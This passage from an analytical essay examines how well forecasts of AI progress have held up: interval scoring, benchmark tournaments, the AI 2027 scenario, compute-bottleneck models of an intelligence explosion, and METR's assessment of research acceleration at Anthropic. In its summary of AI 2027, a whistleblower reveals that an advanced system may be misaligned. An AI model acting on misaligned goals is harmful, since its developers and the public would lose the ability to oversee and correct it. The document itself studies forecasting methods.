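Forecasters can also overcorrect. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, they gave him a chance of about 2 per cent, but he won. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so the later probabilities should have been higher. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Splitting an event into more and more steps can make almost anything look impossible, particularly if the list leaves out other routes to the same result.

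### AI 2027 and the single detailed path

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easy to criticize with the conjunction argument. It tells its story largely month by month. China steals an advanced model from the leading American company early in 2027, AI takes over the company's research during the year, and in October a whistleblower reveals that the newest system may be misaligned. The story then splits into two endings, in which the company either races on or slows down. If ten such events each had an even chance given the ones before, the probability of the full sequence would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

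The scenario's authors do not claim to know that events will follow this path. On its website, they defend the exercise by comparing it to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Working through the whole story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would come next, then discarded the first full draft and started again. They also argue that concrete predictions invite others to state where they disagree, so that people can later see who was right.

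The first part of this defence is strong. Any path described in such detail has a tiny probability, including one in which AI changes very little. A low probability is therefore a reason not to read the story as a forecast, but it is no reason not to write it. The useful probability is that of a broad event common to many stories, such as AI taking over AI research before 2028.

The claim about accountability is weaker, because without a probability for each step, readers have no rule for deciding how many steps have to fail before the whole story counts as wrong. The project's separate forecast for the superhuman coder is easier to score.

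Readers can also misread a single path with a year in its title in the same way as RCP8.5. A note added to the website in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and no other year more than 15, 2027 is the most likely year but will probably be wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's estimate moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and they think a difference of that size matters little operationally. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

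The labour ministry can use the story without believing all of it. Its decision about income support depends on whether AI can do most office work well before 2030 and whether firms then dismiss staff on a large scale, not on Chinese spies or a whistleblower. If forecasters give the first a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 30 per cent chance given the first, this route to mass redundancies has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent. That is above the 15 per cent at which the system pays for itself, and any other route would add to it.

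## How have past ranges held up?

The labour ministry's case for building its income-support system early depends on two forecasts, one of AI capability and one of mass dismissals. How far the ministry should trust them depends on how accurate similar forecasts have been. The record is short and mostly concerns test scores. Forecasters have guessed both too high and too low, and which way they erred seems to depend on what they were forecasting.

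### Scoring a range

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. About 80 per cent of a forecaster's 80 per cent intervals should contain it, but a small sample tests this only roughly. With ten independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss four or more about 12 per cent of the time, so six hits out of ten is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

Coverage is also easy to cheat. Someone who gives 0 to 100 per cent on eight questions and an absurdly narrow interval on two others will usually get exactly 80 per cent. The rule in the previous section for scoring 80 per cent intervals, known as the interval score, prevents this because it also charges for width. Its general form is:

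score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

α is the probability outside the interval, so the penalty for each point of distance is 10 with an 80 per cent interval and 20 with a 90 per cent interval.

The penalty is sized so that forecasters score best by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the upper end of an 80 per cent interval by one point adds 1 to the score, but saves 10 if the outcome lies further up. Raising it therefore improves the expected score only while the forecaster thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance of an outcome beyond that end, so the best place to set it is their own 90th percentile.

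Suppose that in 2021 two people gave 80 per cent intervals for the next year's best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. One chose 8 to 20 per cent and the other 5 to 60. Each forecast is scored by the width of the interval plus 10 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The actual result was 50.3 per cent, so the first person would score 12 + 10 × 30.3 = 315 and the second 55. If the result had been 12 per cent, they would have scored 12 and 55. The narrow interval has the better expected score only if a surprise as large as the real one has less than a 14 per cent chance.

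### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Those two intervals are invented, but professional forecasters did face that question. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year up to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

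| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. A calibrated forecaster who gives four independent 90 per cent intervals will miss on two or more only about 5 per cent of the time. These two misses were probably linked, since both tests measure language models, so the evidence of overconfidence is a little weaker than it would be if they were independent.

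Part of the error may have come from the website, which limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90 per cent interval. He was 90 per cent sure that he would still have missed the MATH result. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. That forecast put a MATH score of 50.3 per cent at around the 75th percentile for 2026, but AI reached that score in 2022.

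The question's closing date also mattered a great deal. The record on MATH had been about 7 per cent until the day the question closed, when the model Minerva's result of 50.3 per cent came out. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked slightly too high. When scores move in jumps, a good range for a fixed date has to allow for both almost no change and a very large one.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month's more information. Their range for MATH was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Two questions are too few to establish that anyone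 is well calibrated, but they do show that some people could see the 2023 results coming, so unpredictability can't explain all the misses.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions. Superforecasters in the tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

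| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (a language benchmark) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Outcomes given a 25 per cent probability should happen a quarter of the time, so such a forecast is not a mistake just because the event occurred. The superforecasters' figures are harder to defend, particularly for the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard ten years before the group's median date.

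The same tournament contained large errors in the other direction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much. Participants underestimated progress in software but were too optimistic about technologies that require building and paying for physical equipment.

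Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The labour ministry could therefore start from the recent trend for a slow-moving variable such as office employment, and ask anyone who wants to depart from it to give a reason.

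### A Millennium Prize Problem

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports the first forecasts from the institute's standing panel of 339 experts. The experts forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 81 per cent or more.

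It took about a year. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

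On the 2040 question, an expert who said 30 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.49, one who said 60 gets 0.16 and one who said 81 gets 0.04. On the 2027 question, the median answer of 10 per cent scores 0.81. As a range of dates, the median expert's 80 per cent interval began in 2027, just after the proof arrived.

A planner could also have mistaken the spread of the experts' answers for a plausible range. The middle half of the experts gave between 30 and 81 per cent for 2040, but that spread only measures how much they disagreed, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

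An event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, but it does fit a pattern. When FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics, launched in December 2024, AI solved 2 per cent of its problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), people were confident that the score would stay below 5 per cent for years, but it reached 10 to 25 per cent within months. However, MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis should not count as four separate failures, because the same improvements in AI reasoning probably contributed to all of them.

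The wording of the question matters here as well. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5 per cent chance of a date before 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude's approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This proof easily meets the panel's standard of substantial help but probably doesn't meet Metaculus' requirement of independence, so the Metaculus forecasters may still be right about their question.

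### Testing the British floor

One end of a range can become outdated years before the date it describes. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science defined the lowest score on its capability axis for 2030 as a future in which AI systems support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Developments in mathematics tested this lower bound within six months.

The Riemann proof is a poor test because of Alpöge's part in it. Four days later, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant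 subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it. It is hard to describe the model's role as merely supporting a discovery.

Someone defending the floor could question both "autonomously" and "breakthroughs". People still decide which problems are worth giving to a model. Adamczewski (2026) points out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. His benchmark makes it easier to settle whether a model worked autonomously, because it gives every model the same 68 open problems, a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance.

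The better defence is in the office's annex, which describes the lowest trajectory more fully. In that trajectory, AI outperforms experts in "verifiable domains", where a computer or a quick test can check the answer, but remains limited at open-ended tasks and at producing novel insights. A Lean proof fits this description well because a computer can check it. The annex lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples for this trajectory and mentions mathematics only for the next one up, but the examples aren't presented as a complete list. Elsewhere the office groups mathematics with coding as a field where AI is already strong.

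This defence works for the trajectory as a whole but not for the sentence about breakthroughs. Companies are unlikely to lose an ability they have already demonstrated, so a floor for 2030 should not be below what AI could do in 2026. The floor is now below that level in mathematics. It still looks reasonable outside fields like mathematics, since the best models of November 2026 failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees' work. The office could fix its axis by setting separate floors for checkable and open-ended work. The floor for open-ended work matters more to the labour ministry, because a proof checker cannot verify work such as an insurance settlement.

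### When progress was slower than forecast

The clearest evidence that errors differ by type of variable comes from forecasts of AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, covering periods from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, but so slightly that it could have been chance. These indicators included the stock-market value of technology companies, which is a poor measure of productivity or of how many firms use AI.

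Benchmark scores can also rise less than forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their *AI 2027* scenario against events. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 AI Digest survey whose respondents also overestimated progress. They expected 88 per cent by the end of the year, and the result was 81.

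By contrast, the survey's forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which was about twice what they had predicted. Revenue shows that customers are buying AI, but not how much of their work they have handed over to it.

The main forecasts for adoption itself have not yet reached their target dates. The median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4.1 per cent in November 2024. That implies growth of about 27 per cent a year. At a steady rate, the share would be close to 7 per cent at the end of 2026. A lower figure would be a reason to re-examine the forecast, but it would not prove the forecast wrong, because adoption might start slowly and then speed up.

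AI has also been surprisingly slow to take over some everyday tasks. One example in *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on predictions, is organising a birthday party for about 20 guests, which involves finding a date, tracking replies and ordering food and a cake within a budget. AI seems to have each of the component abilities, but there was little sign of it doing the whole job. Forecasters who inferred office automation from Olympiad results would make the same mistake on a larger scale, by assuming that AI can do a whole job because it has the component abilities.

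### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that overall measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. By July, a preliminary estimate based on more data was 75 per cent.

| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
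| Effect of AI on the speed of AI software research | Larger | Smaller, mainly because the starting estimate was too high |

The scenario showed AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between roughly August 2027 and December 2028 at 75 per cent. The two men are grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine them. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent even in February. The grade for METR's time horizons depends on what counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the group had published.

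The group's forecasts of future dates have changed much more than these grades. Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The group's December model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also gave later dates than its predecessor.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had started to estimate coding automation from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, because they saw serious weaknesses in relying on METR's time horizons. Less than three months later, the whole group expected a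 Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which lasted 11 weeks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the details. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. A simple calculation from these two numbers gives the speed-up due to AI:

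1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues use this figure. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. If the estimate is right, the range for this driver failed badly within three months. Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher held up much better. In August he gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029, so 2027 was well within his range.

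METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the acceleration was wide, from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With 1.1 in the formula, the speed-up due to AI is only 1.08, which would not count against the August model. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how far off the August range was. The forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher can't be scored until one arrives or 2027 ends without one.

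Forecasters should change their minds when important evidence arrives, so large revisions in both directions don't prove that they forecast badly. But a planner who had relied on the group's dates in late 2025 would have put off work that looked urgent a year later. Planners can use the size of past revisions to judge how much the current date may still move.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

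For each type of variable, forecasters' larger errors tend to go in one direction. If their ranges were simply too narrow, outcomes would fall outside both ends.

| Variable | Direction of past forecasts |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and exam benchmarks | Mostly too low, with some accurate forecasts for 2023 |
| Software engineering benchmark | Too high in 2025 |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low |
| Computing power and research papers | Too high |
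| Clean-energy technology | Far too high |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 per cent intervals of 40 to 60 and the outcome keeps landing at 70. The interval score is 20 + 100 = 120. Widening the interval to 30 to 70 would cut the score to 40, but moving it to 50 to 70 would cut the score to 20. Both new intervals include the outcome, but half of the wider one's extra width is below 40, where no outcomes have landed.

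Forecasters who move their ranges to correct their last error can easily overcorrect. Steinhardt raised his expectations after the 2022 results and did well in 2023, but the 2025 respondents, who had also seen years of rapid progress, forecast too high on SWE-bench. Each row of the table is also based on few independent data points, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Some ranges were probably too narrow as well as misplaced, since Steinhardt says most inexperienced forecasters underestimate how wide a 95 per cent interval has to be.

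The labour ministry could correct each of its two probabilities separately. Forecasters have often expected AI capability to improve more slowly than it did, so the ministry might raise the chance of sufficiently capable AI from 60 to 75 per cent. They have also expected changes that take equipment and money to come sooner than they did, so it might lower the chance of mass dismissals from 30 to 20 per cent. The product is then 0.75 × 0.2, or 15 per cent, which is exactly the point at which the income-support system pays for itself. Forecasts of mass dismissals have almost no track record, so the ministry would learn more from a survey of employers' plans than from another forecast of what AI will be able to do.

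## Which drivers do forecasters disagree about?

The labour ministry's 15 per cent combines the chance that AI will be able to do most office work well before 2030 with the chance that employers will then dismiss staff on a large scale. Well-informed people would give very different figures for each. Sarma and colleagues organise such disagreements around three cruxes: whether present methods are enough to reach AGI (the capability crux), how fast AI improves once it does much of the research on AI (the takeoff crux), and how quickly capable AI changes the economy (the diffusion crux). They describe four typical sets of answers.

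| Position | Present methods | Takeoff | Diffusion | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Enough, with small improvements | Short, because AI speeds up research | Probably rapid | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift, nearer end | Need targeted innovations | Gradual | Uncertain | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
| Paradigm shift, sceptical end | Face fundamental limits | Too early to ask | Not specified | AGI in the 2050s or later |
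| Economic sceptic | May improve fast | Perhaps fast inside laboratories | Slow | Economic change in the 2040s or later |

Few people fit one row exactly. The ministry doesn't have to pick a row, but it needs to know what evidence would move a forecaster from one to another.

### Are present methods enough?

Developers of today's leading models rely on scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in a model's prediction errors as compute and data increase. People who expect present methods to suffice point out that these laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. They also take the competence that the same kind of training has produced in fields as different as coding and medicine as a sign that the models are learning something general.

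Many sceptics accept that test scores will keep rising but doubt that this will lead to general intelligence. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that a system trained to predict the next piece of text lacks a model of the world and so can't plan. In a stronger version of the argument, such systems also can't invent the methods that would replace them, so progress depends on people inventing those methods.

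The evidence from 2025 fits steady progress better than a leap or a plateau. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen a reasonable case that much larger training runs would bring time horizons to about 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. Time horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but the larger runs had produced no very large jump. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so there is still no plateau on tasks with checkable answers.

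It is harder to say whether this carries over to other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research on AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. That result counts against present systems but not necessarily their successors, and the group plans to repeat the test regularly with better models. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 have weakened the claim that such systems can't produce new ideas, at least in mathematics.

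Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. It would help to know whether the resulting models can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about cause and effect, and complete long chains of steps without going wrong. Better benchmark scores would not settle the disagreement, because both camps expect them.

### Computing power, algorithms or data?

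People who agree that scaling works still disagree about which input deserves the credit. Figures from earlier sections allow a rough split. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and GATE's sources put the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 2.5 times. Effective compute has therefore grown by 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the share due to compute is

ln 5 / ln 12.5 ≈ 64 per cent

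This calculation leaves out data and treats compute and algorithms as independent. They aren't independent if researchers need experiments to find better algorithms, because experiments also use compute. This matters for the next few years because Lifland and Kokotajlo expect both training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly. If compute only doubled each year and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would grow fivefold a year instead of 12.5-fold. If algorithmic progress also slowed, effective compute would grow even less.

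Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Optimists expect synthetic data to fill the gap. That is easiest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can discard wrong answers. This may be one reason for the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

### Does automated research speed itself up?

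Researchers define a fast takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A rapid advance from human-level to superintelligent AI in a laboratory could therefore be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition before it affected economic output.

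People who expect a gradual takeoff argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, so outsiders will see each step before the next. Those who expect a rapid takeoff answer that all these steps could happen within months inside one company, before it releases the results. A third group expects computing power to limit the speedup, because researchers have to test ideas in experiments, and even a million AI researchers can't run more experiments than their chips allow.

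Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem, called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed of progress in AI software, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour (human and AI together), a is the weight on compute, and r measures how easily labour can replace compute. Set today's K, L and Y to 1. With a = 0.5 and r = −1, the formula becomes

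Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

As L grows, 0.5/L approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so unlimited AI labour would at most double the speed of progress if compute stayed fixed. For any negative r, the ceiling on Y is a^(1/r), and when r is zero or positive there is no ceiling. The table gives the speed of progress relative to today, with compute fixed and a = 0.5.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
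|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.61 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

Davidson, who built the takeoff model described earlier, discusses the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of r in other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate for American manufacturing equivalent to an r of −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6.

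Davidson thinks these figures are too low for AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that raising every researcher from the level of the median employee to that of the best would make progress six times as fast. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

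He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible because clever researchers could find many ways to save compute, and he concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This step is weaker than the others because it derives r from a judgement about the ceiling, which is what the two sides disagree about. He also keeps a at 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important, but with r = −1, lowering a to 0.1 would raise the ceiling from 2 to 10.

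Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He argues that varying r between −0.2 and 0 would make little difference in the early stages. That is true at ten times today's labour, but at 1,000 times, progress is about three times as fast with r = 0 as with r = −0.2.

### What the laboratories' spending shows

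Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the parameter from AI companies' choices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They expressed it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, more of one helps little without more of the other.

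Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs. If compute could not easily replace labour, that share should have risen. The fall gives an estimate of σ = 2.58, or r ≈ 0.61, which is the bottom row of the table.

However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than just any compute. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the share of spending that went to wages still fell. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support either no ceiling or a very low one, depending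 on whether the input is total compute or experiments close in size to the largest models.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the version with experiments, this assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Davidson believes that this number fell a great deal worldwide, and argues against the bottleneck on the grounds that algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years if such experiments were essential. That is a good argument against the extreme case of σ = 0, but it is less convincing against a milder bottleneck, because the companies were also hiring more researchers, which could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

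Even without a compute bottleneck, progress might not become explosive, because good ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × Y^λ. A φ below 1 means each further percentage gain is harder than the last, and a λ below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, so φ = 0.5 would be enough with λ = 0.6 but not with λ = 0.4. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since human researchers could then have started explosive growth without AI.

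### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains newer evidence, including the 1.9-fold acceleration from the previous section. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

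This looks like strong support for the view that AI research speeds itself up, but it is weak evidence about the ceiling. Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7, which is below the ceiling of 2 in the top row of the table. Reaching a speed of 1.7 would take 5.7 times as much research labour as before if r = −1, but only 2.5 times as much if r = 0.61. To tell which value of r is closer, outsiders would need to know how much labour AI had added. A speed well above 2 with research compute held constant would be much more informative, because it would rule out r = −1 with equal weights.

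Asking staff how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to measure the added labour. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI but believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people are probably no better at judging their own speed.

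Research compute didn't stay constant either, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute that runs experiments, not the training compute that METR had ruled out as the explanation. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more of it for them. Tadepalli uses a version of the production function with r = 0, in which progress is proportional to

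labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose labour and compute both grew 1.9-fold. Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.9^0.55 ≈ 1.42 times as fast, which is 47 per cent of the increase. That is close to Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below 50 per cent, compared with METR's estimate of about 80 per cent. The extra compute alone would account for 37 per cent, and the remaining 16 per cent comes from having both. Forecasters can reasonably disagree about how to credit that 16 per cent, and about whether to credit AI for extra chips that a company bought because of AI.

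The attribution matters for judging whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI rather than compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has already crossed the threshold, although she did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. Someone who accepted Tadepalli's figure could argue that it hasn't.

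*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of automated research, uses "compute" in yet another sense, to mean the computing power that runs the AI researchers themselves. The model deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so forecasters who rely on it can't answer the bottleneck argument, whatever the equations imply about an intelligence explosion.

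Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 depends less on this dispute than it may seem. One of their simpler methods extends the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. The bottleneck matters more after that, because it could determine whether the ministry has months or years between AI that can do research and AI that can do everything else.

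### Can capable AI remove its own barriers?

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their argument doesn't depend on models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who came to agree with them after being disappointed by GPT-5 may have misunderstood the argument.

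By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing advanced AI as transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities do.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two for discovery and eight for trials and approval. Instant discovery would save two years, while halving the time for trials and approval would save four. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard the eight years as fixed, and they criticise people who stop thinking once they have found a bottleneck. They want to know what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators would have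 to change.

People who expect rapid diffusion reply that past technologies that spread slowly couldn't help with their own adoption. Electric motors didn't redesign factories, but a sufficiently capable AI could learn how a firm works, rewrite its software and train its staff. Competition would push hesitant firms to follow. On this view, slow adoption so far is very weak evidence about how fast more capable AI will spread, because today's systems can't yet do these things.

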